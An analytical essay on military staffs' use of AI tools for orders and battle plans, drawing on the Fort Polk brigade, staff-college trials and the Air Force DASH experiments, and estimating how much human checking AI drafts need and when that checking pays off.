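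The draft also came early, by about hour 13 of a 23-hour cycle, which left roughly ten hours before the order went out. Under the Army's rule of thumb, course of action development ends at the halfway point, here after 11.5 hours. If the brigade kept to that schedule, it had a written draft before the main wargame, and some officers could check the draft while others wargamed. But a wargame changes the plan, so somebody has to recheck the altered parts of the draft.

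The brigade used AI in four other ways:

- One tool extracted tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines from the division's order. The staff then sent the battalions a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the mission, according to the captains, or in under half an hour, according to Bell.
- A second tool drafted parts of the mission analysis for the staff to refine.
- Once the planners had settled the scheme of maneuver, a tool drafted timelines, warning orders and synchronization tools. AI also helped keep these products consistent as the plan changed.
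- The executive officer had a tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack breached thirty minutes early, and took them to the synchronization meeting.

The last use needs almost no verification, since a bad question wastes only a few seconds of a meeting.

The plans officer built the courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, rather than asking AI to generate them. People also determined the commander's intent, selected the decisive operation, authorized fires, accepted risk and signed the orders. Lajeunesse and colleagues argue that these decisions belong to command, which an officer cannot delegate to a machine. Bell gave a technical reason for not using AI to develop courses of action, telling reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space."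 That remark became the main point of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). A better model could remove Bell's objection without affecting the captains' argument about command.

### The errors that section chiefs caught

The captains call polished but wrong output "hidden confidence." They list four kinds of error from their planning: incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and time-distance calculations off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors. The captains warn that any one of them could have led to fratricide, a missed linkup or a breakdown in synchronization if a unit had acted on it. They do not report how long the checks took, but the errors are specific enough to allow rough estimates.

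Most wrong unit designations are quick to find. An order's task organization lists the units and who commands them, and someone can check every unit name in the text against that list in perhaps ten minutes. This will catch a battalion that does not exist, but not a task given to the wrong battalion, because both battalions are on the list. Only a reader who knows the plan will notice that mistake, which is more harmful because two battalions may head for one objective while nobody goes to another.

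A phase line is a named line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement. The captains do not explain what they mean by an inverted one, but most likely the draft had put two lines in the wrong order. Suppose a company should stop at Phase Line Red, and the artillery may fire freely beyond it. If the draft has the company stop at Phase Line Blue, farther forward, the company will walk into the area where the artillery may fire. Both lines are real, so searching for their names won't reveal the error. An officer has to read the text while tracing the movement on the map, which might take fifteen minutes for the whole order and is worth the time to prevent fratricide.

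Invented control measures are the easiest to catch. A control measure is any line, point or area that an order uses to coordinate units, such as a checkpoint. Someone can search for each name in the division's order and on the brigade's map overlay. A name that appears in neither is new or invented, and a simple program could list all such names in seconds. The error is also fairly likely to be noticed later, because a battalion that cannot find a checkpoint on its map will probably call and ask. The danger is that it guesses the location and tells nobody. Rosenberger's *Insights from the National Training Center’s Opposing Force, Pt. 3* describes a routine that would help. After issuing an order, the opposing force's commander gives everyone a ten-minute break, and then the subordinate commanders brief back what they are to do, when and where.

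Time-distance errors take longest to find. Suppose a company has to march 18 kilometers at night. The march takes nine hours at 2 kilometers an hour and eight at 2.25, so a slightly optimistic speed can put the plan off by an hour. An officer who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss this error. Measuring the main routes and questioning the speeds might take half an hour. An officer with ten minutes should check the movements that other units' timings depend on, because a company that reaches a river crossing late may hold up a brigade, while one that reaches an empty assembly area an hour late loses only about an hour.

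The table applies the break-even test to these estimates, using the five-battalion brigade from the earlier examples. The values are illustrative, and each check finds four out of five errors. "Off the path" means that an officer checks while others continue work on the critical path, and "on the path" means that the whole brigade waits for the check.

| Error | Minutes to check | Loss in unit-hours | Break-even rate, off the path | Break-even rate, on the path |
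|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | 10 | 20 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Inverted phase lines | 15 | 60 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Invented control measure | 10 | 5 | 2% | 21% |
| Time-distance error | 30 | 30 | 1% | 10% |

The loss for phase lines includes only delay and disruption. A commander who adds the lives at risk will get a much lower break-even rate.

The brigade saw each kind of error at least once while writing three orders, which suggests a rate of at least one order in three. But three orders is a very small sample. If exactly one of them had contained a given error, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from just under 1 percent to 91 percent. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, and the break-even test counts only serious ones. If the rate of serious errors were only a tenth of one in three, or about 3.3 percent, every check in the table would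 still be worth doing off the critical path, but only the phase-line check would be worth making the whole brigade wait.

One officer would need 65 minutes for all four checks, and the brigade had about ten hours after its first draft, so the staff had plenty of time for them. The captains do not describe any check that the staff skipped, so readers cannot tell from their account what would have happened if the staff had skipped one.

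A reader can see all four of the listed errors on the page. The captains do not mention omissions, such as a task in the division's order that the extraction tool failed to list. Finding one requires reading the division's order, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. Lajeunesse and colleagues say the extraction was faster and less error-prone than manual scanning, but they give no figures, and testing that claim would require a careful manual reading for comparison. An unnoticed omission matters most in the first warning order, because the staff issued it faster than anything else and the battalions began planning from it at once.

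The volume of intelligence reports raises the same problem. Bell said that drone sensors generated more than 25,000 reports in ten days and that the brigade processed all of them with AI. Reading each one for a minute would have taken 417 hours, enough to keep nearly two analysts working around the clock for the ten days. Bell did not say how many of the reports anyone read. A staff could have a person read a sample of them, along with every report that bears on a decision the commander is about to make.

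### Whether AI bought time for judgment

Lajeunesse and colleagues consider the 23-hour orders less important than the "cognitive time" that AI freed for the commander and staff to understand the problem, visualize the fight and weigh risks. The claim is plausible because turning notes into formatted paragraphs takes hours and involves little judgment. But they do not report the hours saved, the hours spent checking or the number of errors in the published orders, and they have no comparison brigade.

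The Army's rule of thumb allots about 3.5 to 4.6 hours of a 23-hour cycle to orders production. With the dictation method, the brigade had a first draft after 50 minutes, including the time spent dictating, which suggests the method saved at most three or four hours on that step, before anyone corrected the draft. The other tools may have saved more. People also make mistakes when they write orders by hand, so only the additional checking that an AI draft needs should be subtracted from the saving.

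Bell said that AI let the staff spend more time wargaming, a little over four hours on average, but did not say how long the staff used to spend. Without that baseline, the figure is not evidence of extra time. In a 23-hour cycle, the rule of thumb allots about seven to eight hours in total to wargaming, comparing courses of action and getting one approved, and four hours of wargaming fits comfortably within that.

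Bell's more impressive claim is that the brigade published its defensive order 72 hours earlier than most do at the training center. Brigades there tend to publish at about the time Geronimo's reconnaissance moves forward, he said, and their battalions then struggle to plan and prepare positions. By his account, this brigade's battalions put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed and added more obstacles, and the defense held through three chemical attacks and an attempted robotic breach.

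AI drafting cannot account for all 72 hours. If this order took 23 hours like the others, the staff began work about 95 hours before the defense started. A brigade that began then and published at the usual time would have spent all 95 hours on one order, so this brigade probably also started earlier than most. It also helped that Geronimo never located either of its command posts, which Bell said could plan continuously, and that the staff had spent a year building AI into its planning.

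Brigades do often run late. Howry, Goble and Lewis (2021) write in *Fighting for Time at JRTC* that the MDMP typically takes too much time. But staffs wrote some orders quickly long before language models existed. In *Battle Rhythm*, an older article about the same training center, Hanley and Riley proposed a schedule in which a brigade staff writes a fragmentary order, a short order that changes an existing one, in about six hours. A full operations order is much larger, so the two times are not directly comparable. Hanley and Riley also describe how slow higher staffs affect a platoon leader, who on the usual schedule began planning at ten at night or later, under a poncho, with a red flashlight between the teeth.

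Another unit's exercise shows how much preparation time can matter in a defense. Colonel Donald Neal commanded the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in the exercise Saber Junction 25. In *Saber Junction 25*, Neal (2026) recounts how the regiment planned its defense late and left its obstacle belt incomplete, and how the enemy broke through at a seam between two units. The regiment can't serve as the comparison brigade that Fort Polk lacked, because it fought in a different exercise. Neal also blames the late planning partly on an operations officer who was too absorbed in the current fight to manage it, a problem that faster drafting would not have solved.

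The defensive order at Fort Polk came early, which also weakens the case for skipping checks there. An hour matters less to a battalion that has finished its obstacles, rehearsed and started on extras than to one that still has half its obstacles to build. Another hour spent checking the order would have left the brigade's battalions 71 hours instead of 72 before the enemy's reconnaissance arrived.

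### Named validators and written limits

The captains recommend that a brigade set up three controls before it adopts AI: a single authoritative source for its information, a version-control process, and a named validator for each class of product. They say that a brigade using AI without these controls would be worse off than one that did not use AI. Their evidence does not test this claim, because they describe their own staff as disciplined about validation.

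When several people could check a movement table, each may skip it, assuming someone else will do it. Naming a validator would prevent this common failure. If the brigade engineer has to approve every obstacle overlay, for example, everyone knows who is responsible. Named validators work less well for inconsistencies between products. The maneuver plan and the fire support plan may use the same phase line, and each validator can approve a plan that makes sense on its own even though the two conflict. A brigade would also need to assign someone to compare them. It should have validators record what they checked, because a signature could mean anything from a full recalculation to a glance.

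Lajeunesse and colleagues also want units to write limits on AI into their standard procedures before operations put those limits under pressure. They say AI should not write the commander's intent or the decisive operation, and a person must explicitly validate any product that needs a commander's approval. Setting these limits early makes sense because a tired staff with an hour left and a fluent draft ready would find it hard to make a rule against using it.

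These limits cover what AI may write, but not which checks a staff should drop first when it cannot do them all. The captains treat every AI product as unvalidated until a person has checked it, which is practical with ten hours left after the first draft. When a brigade has only twelve hours before execution, it has 36 to 48 minutes for orders production. The four checks above would take one officer 65 minutes. Four officers working at once could finish in 30, leaving 6 to 18 minutes to write and send the order. A staff could set its priorities in advance in a written list. For instance, a program would search for invented names, an officer would always trace the phase lines on the map, and another would check only the timings that other units depend on.

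Bell's remarks in June show that the brigade limited where it used AI. He said it put AI on the staffs, where the brigade could manage it, and DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports that he insisted soldiers still be able to fight without the technology. He gave no further information about how many errors the brigade found or how long it spent checking.

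The captains likewise warn that commercial cloud models may be unusable for planning when an enemy is jamming communications. Their own tools ran in a connected, unclassified training environment. One constraint has since eased a little. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon opened a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. That version still can't be used for classified orders or by a command post that has lost its connection.

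The captains therefore advise staffs to rehearse planning without AI. This could also provide the comparison that their account lacks. A brigade could write one order by hand and a similar one with AI, then record the hours spent drafting and checking each and the number of corrections issued after publication. Two officers could also check the same draft separately to estimate how many errors both had missed. If one found eight errors, the other found six, and four were the same, they would have found ten between them. The standard estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4, or twelve, so about two errors would remain in the order.

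## Staff-college trials: hours saved and checking left uncounted

The brigade at Fort Polk had no staff working by hand for comparison, but a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College did. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Skyler Kepley, describes the trial. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the second planning step, with very little help from AI. Two other students produced a parallel briefing with AI agents, which are language models that each have their own instructions and reference documents. The 14 students took about 5 hours, and the pair took 2, one to set up the agents and one to produce the briefing.

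The pair built four agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform. The first used the whole scenario and the Army's manuals to write running estimates and lists of tasks, constraints and risks. The second handled only intelligence. The third merged their output into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and the fourth turned everything into slides without access to the original order. An officer verifying a slide might therefore have to trace it through two earlier drafts to reach a source.

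### What the ratings measure

Weist and Kepley rate the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one overall, where 100 percent is an exact match, and 90 percent equivalent without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. The intelligence section scored 30 percent because the agent could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but not draw them. The briefing also lacked risk assessments, which the authors attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions.

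The ratings measured how closely the agents' work matched the students', not how accurate it was. If the 14 students had misread the enemy's strength, the agents would have been rated higher for making the same mistake than for getting it right. The authors considered the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students' versions, but the highest possible rating was for an exact match, so an improvement counted as a difference. They don't say who assigned the ratings.

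A better test would check both briefings for errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends that an auditor examine both groups' finished work without knowing which group used AI. Such an audit would have shown whether the faster briefing was also worse, and by how much.

### How much checking the saving could pay for

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. The second analyst is faster but leaves both errors for someone else to find. The article doesn't report how long checking took, so the college's two-hour figure could describe either kind of work.

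The reported times show how much checking could be added to the AI route before it stopped saving time. The human team's total is slightly uncertain. The article gives it as 5 hours, but the listed parts are 4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour making slides and half an hour of rehearsals, which add up to 5.5. The article may have left the rehearsals out of the total, or some of the work may have overlapped.

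| Measure | By hand | With AI | Room for extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, stated total | 5 h | 2 h | 3 h |
| Elapsed time, sum of the parts | 5.5 h | 2 h | 3.5 h |
| Person-hours, stated total | 70 | 4 | 66 |
| Person-hours, sum of the parts | 77 | 4 | 73 |

On the stated totals, a staff on a deadline would run out of time for checking long before it used up the labor it had saved. The two students could check for three hours before they were as slow as the staff of 14, and those six person-hours of checking would still leave 60 saved. If all 14 students checked, three hours would give them 42 person-hours. Using all 66 saved person-hours would take them about 4 hours 43 minutes, and the briefing would then be ready well after the handmade one.

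Some of the three hours must also go to finishing the briefing, including drawing the maps and writing the risk assessments. If the 40 percent that didn't match would take the full staff 40 percent of the original five hours, that would use two hours and leave one for checking. This assumption is crude because a rating doesn't measure work.

The other 12 students could do much of this while the agents run. In two hours, they could draw the graphics and each read part of the order, listing its tasks and constraints independently of the AI. All 14 could then spend half an hour comparing those lists with the AI's to catch omissions. The whole job would take 2.5 hours and 35 person-hours, half as many of each as the human staff needed.

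*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study of civilian office work, suggests how long a proper review takes. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations and estimated the time saved if an expert reviewed each draft and did the task by hand when no draft was good enough. According to Lijo, the expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 wrote a draft in about four and a half minutes. Even if every draft had been perfect, review would have limited the overall speedup to about 3.6 times. When the time spent redoing rejected work is included, trying the model once per task was only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand.

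At the same 27 percent, reviewing the college's briefing would take about 1 hour 21 minutes. This would bring the AI route to 3 hours 21 minutes, which is still faster. But if the staff had to start again from scratch, they would need another five hours. If this happened to one briefing in three, the AI would save no time on average. Handmade briefings also need review, so this estimate somewhat understates the AI's advantage. The trial also used models comparable to GPT-4.1, and newer ones should produce fewer unusable drafts.

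### Human validation as an answer to critics

Weist and Kepley acknowledge that staffs may accept an AI's text because it is polished and uses the right doctrinal terms. They also note that a well-organized draft can hide a disagreement over priorities that a human staff would have argued out. They call these concerns legitimate in principle, but reply that rigorous human validation, training in how to task an AI, and the commander's oversight "directly mitigate these risks."

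The trial provides no evidence for that reply. The article doesn't report how long anyone spent validating the briefing, how many errors they found, or how many they missed. The one fault it reports, the missing risk assessments, may have been easy to notice because there was a complete human briefing to compare against. A staff that uses agents to avoid writing a briefing by hand won't have a human version for comparison.

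A game at the Army War College gives a reason for doubt. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that asked Donovan, the military AI system, for a plan in July 2025. The plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits, and the players realized this only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost, even though people were in the loop the whole time. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

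In *DeepFact*, a controlled study by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden some claims with known answers in the reports, and the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims were faulty, so the specialists must have misjudged about a quarter of the faulty ones even if they also misjudged every sound one. They knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

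Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds. In each round, AI systems disputed existing verdicts and the specialists decided which side had better evidence. A staff could copy this by having a second model challenge the draft and cite the paragraph of the order behind each objection. An officer would then settle specific disputes, though errors that neither model noticed would remain.

In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of planted errors, wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct outputs, and rarely changed their own ratings afterward. At that catch rate, a briefing with five errors would reach the commander with about three still in it.

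### Ninety seconds for a thousand words

Another trial at the college does report checking time. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes an exercise in November 2025 in which two groups of 16 officers wargamed a joint campaign. After each turn, an AI agent returned a result of 800 to 1,200 words, including tables of losses and supplies. The officers then huddled for 60 to 90 seconds to review it. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two.

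At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, one person needs three to five minutes just to read such a result. Sixteen officers could cover it in 90 seconds by taking a section each, but then nobody would see whether the sections agreed. The officers did make useful corrections, such as raising the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated its missile salvos. They also corrected optimistic loss estimates using probability tables prepared in advance, which make this kind of check quick. The authors, an instructor team and four students, say the adjustments took little time, but they don't report how many errors the huddles missed.

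Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, puts the average turn at about 20 minutes, including follow-up prompts. A 90-second huddle is 7.5 percent of that. Doubling it would have added less than 15 minutes across the nine turns, and the groups easily had time for that.

A different wargame shows how a check can look more independent than it is. In the trial described in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, which Small Wars Journal also published, one turn left a friendly battalion at 75 percent strength after it attacked a larger force. The staff thought this too optimistic, so they reran the turn with weaker air and artillery support, and the battalion's strength fell to between 55 and 70 percent. The paper concluded that the model's original logic was sound.

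The reruns showed that the staff had assumed too little fire support. But a model that exaggerated the effect of artillery would have produced the same pattern. To test the 75 percent figure, someone would have had to calculate it by hand from the doctrinal tables.

### Officers use AI most where they know least

Who checks a draft matters as much as how long they spend checking it. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate of the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, report on the college's 2024–25 planning exercises. A few students had access to a language model in four of the five exercises. According to surveys and the vendor's usage data, they used it most in mission analysis. They were also more willing to use it outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when the exercise assigned him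 to be a sustainment or information planner.

In the final exercise, many students worked in their own fields and saw little need for the model. The staffs were also much larger, so students could ask each other instead. Chapa and Cantu's evidence can't separate these two causes, and it includes no measure of errors or checking.

The pattern is still worrying because mission analysis is slow to check. Many of its products are lists drawn from the higher headquarters' order, so checking them for omissions means reading the order. A reader from outside the field also has to look up terms and planning factors that a specialist knows, and may not notice what is missing.

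The table applies the break-even test to a fuel request from the five-battalion brigade described earlier. The values are illustrative, and a serious error causes a loss of 40 unit-hours.

| Checker | Minutes | Chance of finding an error | Break-even rate, off the critical path | Break-even rate, on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics officer | 5 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Artillery officer in a logistics job | 20 | 40% | 1.0% | 10.4% |

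If 5 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, the brigade should wait for the logistics officer's check but not for the artillery officer's. The artillery officer therefore has good reason to skip the check, but the brigade will then send out ten times as many bad fuel requests as it would if the logistics officer checked them. Before skipping the check, the staff should see whether it can borrow a logistics officer for five minutes.

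Aich's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes an elective at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches more junior officers, where 13 students built AI planning tools. Students who knew planning well quickly spotted invented facts and weak assumptions, while weaker planners often struggled to recognize flaws in polished, tactically plausible products. This is an instructor's observation, without error counts, but civilian studies suggest the same.

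Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals AI analyses of sales data, described in plain language. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses to the best reviewers. No flaw was caught by everyone, and participants overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 11 percent of participants said they did not verify AI output at all, and attributed most missing verification to a lack of subject knowledge.

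### When a novice is still better off with the draft

An officer in an unfamiliar job may still gain the most from AI, because the alternative is that officer's own unaided work. Suppose the artillery officer, working alone, would make serious errors in 30 percent of fuel requests, while the model would make them in 10 percent. Using the model's draft unchecked would cut the error rate to 10 percent, and the weak check in the table would cut it to 6 percent. A logistics officer who makes serious errors in only 5 percent of requests has much less to gain.

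Some evidence from civilian work supports this. Lijo summarizes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which less-skilled workers resolved 30 percent more cases an hour with AI and also did better work. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work declined slightly.

A student group at the Army's staff college had a similar reason to use AI. It had no intelligence officer for an exercise in which it had to work out which of five plans the enemy was following (Noll and McConnell, 2026, *Designing AI Integration*). The students gave the model Claude each of 40 incoming reports and debated its running assessment. They noticed that it gave less weight than they did to heavy bridging equipment on one route, so they could question at least some of its judgments without a specialist. Noll and McConnell do not say which plan the enemy followed, so it is unclear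 whether Claude or the students had the better estimate.

The gain depends on the model being good at the task, which is hard for a novice to judge. Lijo also reviews an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it poorly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6 percent of the time. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, took 26.2 minutes and was right only 60 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that using the model was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

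If a staff has a logistics officer, the artillery officer can take the draft and the logistics officer can check it, so the artillery officer's unaided work is the wrong comparison. But specialists have their own bias. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The staff should therefore ask the logistics officer to recompute the fuel request from the supply report, rather than just say whether it looks right.

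## The Air Force DASH trials: plans produced faster than people can review them

A staff-college briefing is a single document, so an officer who knows the subject can check all of it, but the US Air Force has tested AI tools that produce hundreds of plans. It tested them in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, most from private companies, build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during an operation.

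The DASH tasks come from an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that each decision feeds the next. DASH-1 covered identifying which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield, DASH-2 covered choosing a weapon or other system, and DASH-3 covered building a course of action around that choice. These courses of action are much smaller than an Army brigade's. Each deals with one problem, such as striking a target or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and battle managers may have only minutes to write one.

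### Three rounds in 2025

In the DASH-1 trial in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with new AI software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold and that the machines' errors were on par with people's. The run with AI came second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

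DASH-2 followed in July. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, said that people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI produced 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of the AI's plans were not viable, and their faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of AI proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

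The official account of DASH-2, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable and describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. This is compatible with Claude's remarks if people also wrote many unworkable plans, but the Air Force published no viability rate for people in that round. For one tool, it reported that about 70 percent of recommendations were valid and that one correction to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

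DASH-3 began in September 2025 and added British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people's plans. Seven teams built tools for this round, but Henley gives a viability figure only for the best tool.

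Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, qualified the human planners' results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them about 20 pages of new material. People forgot or misremembered what they had read. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. With familiar weapons and data, more than 48 percent of the operators' plans would probably have been viable.

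### Which tools were language models, and who judged the plans

The Air Force has not disclosed which tools were language models or which companies built the DASH-2 and DASH-3 tools. Raft, a company that took part in DASH-1, announced that its platform combined AI agents with "both limited and large language models." In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund lists large language models among the technologies in the 2025 experiments but does not tie them to a particular tool. Conventional software can also rank weapons against targets. The DASH figures are therefore weak evidence about how often a language model would get a plan wrong.

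Ohlund said that the team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, but a plan can fail even if it contains no invented facts. The infrared weapon in Claude's example could have been real, available and in range, and still have been the wrong choice in cloudy weather.

The published accounts also leave out the Air Force's criteria for viability, the number of plans scored and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Henley reports that the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, so people had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. A closed airfield tests a plan differently from cloud over the target, so the 97 percent figure may not cover the kind of fault that Claude described in DASH-2.

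A viable plan may also be unfinished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The one-minute figure doesn't include the time needed to finish them.

### Linked tools in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which linked tools for all three decisions. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the tool, the team completed five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. Ten minutes is enough for two five-minute reviews if the team does nothing else. Sochia did not say how much of that time the team spent checking, and the team had also had a week's practice.

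Linking the tools creates more chances for error. If each of three steps is right 97 percent of the time, all three are right 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, the figure drops to 73 percent. At 97 percent per step, 67 percent of plans would get all 13 battle management decisions right. These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. The Air Force has not published a viability rate for MASH to compare with them. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the data analysis was still under way.

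A Space Force member led the crew in another DASH round in July 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software gave operators and developers immediate measurements of each trial, but includes no error or viability figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges may disagree about which plans for such problems are viable.

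### Fifty minutes of review for eight seconds of output

None of these accounts reports how long people took to review a plan. If it took five minutes to compare each plan's weapons, timings and routes with the source data, reviewing the ten plans from DASH-2 would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as people took to write three plans.

Plans written by people need review as well. Reviewing three of them would take 15 minutes, bringing the total for the human route to 31 minutes. The AI route is still 19 minutes slower, although it ends with ten reviewed plans instead of three. It would be as fast as the human route only if each review took about 2 minutes 16 seconds or less. Five battle managers could share the ten plans and finish in ten minutes, but this would use the same 50 minutes of labor, and each manager would know only two plans well.

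These tools can also produce far more than ten plans. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. At five minutes per solution, it would take 25 hours to review the solutions to one problem and 500 hours to review everything one tool produced in that hour.

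Nobody would try to read all the solutions, so the tools ranked them. The tools often gave reasons for the ranking, which made battle managers more confident. But a true reason can leave out a solution's flaw. For example, "closest available aircraft" could be a correct reason for choosing the infrared weapon, but an operator who checked it would learn nothing about the cloud.

A staff can review every plan, review only the one it means to use, or ask the tool for fewer plans. The table compares these approaches for a tool whose plans are viable 70 percent of the time, like the uncorrected tool in DASH-2. Its figures hold if the reviewer makes no mistakes and a fault in one plan does not make the others more likely to fail.

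| Approach | Review time | Chance of finding a viable plan | Average number of viable plans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all ten | 50 min | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| Review only the top plan | 5 min | 70% | 0.7 |
| Work down the list until one passes, up to three | 7 min on average, 15 at most | 97% | 1.0 |
| Ask for three and review them all | 15 min | 97% | 2.1 |

If a staff needs only one workable plan, the best approach is to review the list in order and stop at the first plan that works. Asking for three plans and reviewing them all takes about eight minutes longer on average and usually gives the commander a choice. Reviewing all ten takes another 35 minutes, and few commanders would gain much from having seven workable plans instead of two.

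Plans from one tool are unlikely to be independent, though. If an algorithm ignores cloud cover, it may propose infrared weapons in all ten plans. In the extreme case, either all ten plans are viable or none is. Every approach then has a 70 percent chance of finding a viable plan, and reviewing the other nine wastes 45 minutes. When the top plan fails, the reviewer should therefore check the rest for the same fault before reading any of them in full. Comparing the weapon in each plan with the forecast might take two minutes for all ten.

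The top plan may also be worse than average, because an algorithm that ignores a constraint can favor plans that violate it. Suppose a nearby aircraft with an infrared weapon could strike in 8 minutes, and a distant one with a radar-guided weapon in 20. An algorithm that ignores cloud will rank the infrared plan first because it is faster, even if cloud would block the weapon's sensor. A staff that reads only one plan should read the one it intends to use, however highly it is ranked.

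Ohlund argues that generating many plans keeps options open as the situation changes. A staff can get this benefit without reviewing every plan if it marks the spare plans as unreviewed and allows five minutes to review one before using it. Those five minutes may be hard to find, because the staff will turn to a spare plan just when its first one has failed.

Ranking can also lose good plans. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes an arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and prioritizes the recommendations and a person makes only some final decisions. That person might never see the best plan if the computer ranked it fortieth. The staff could get some idea of whether the ranking works by occasionally reading a lower-ranked plan.

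### When the tool makes fewer mistakes than people

If the DASH-3 figures held everywhere, 3 percent of the best tool's plans would fail, compared with 52 percent of plans written by people. An officer who would use a colleague's plan unread would then have little reason to read the tool's. But once the staff has the tool's plan, it has to decide whether a review would improve it, and that depends on the reviewer as well as the tool.

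A reviewer can miss a faulty plan or reject a sound one. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44 percent of errors and wrongly questioned 10 percent of correct outputs. These rates can serve as a proxy for a battle manager's.

Suppose a reviewer with those rates checks 100 plans from the tool whose plans are 97 percent viable. On average, the reviewer rejects 1.3 of the 3 faulty plans and 9.7 of the 97 sound ones. If people write the 11 replacements and 48 percent are viable, as in DASH-3, only about 5 will work. The review lowers viability from 97 percent to 92.6 percent, and each replacement takes about 19 minutes to write.

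| Tool's viability | No review | People rewrite rejected plans | Staff uses the tool's next plan instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 72.7% | 77.1% |

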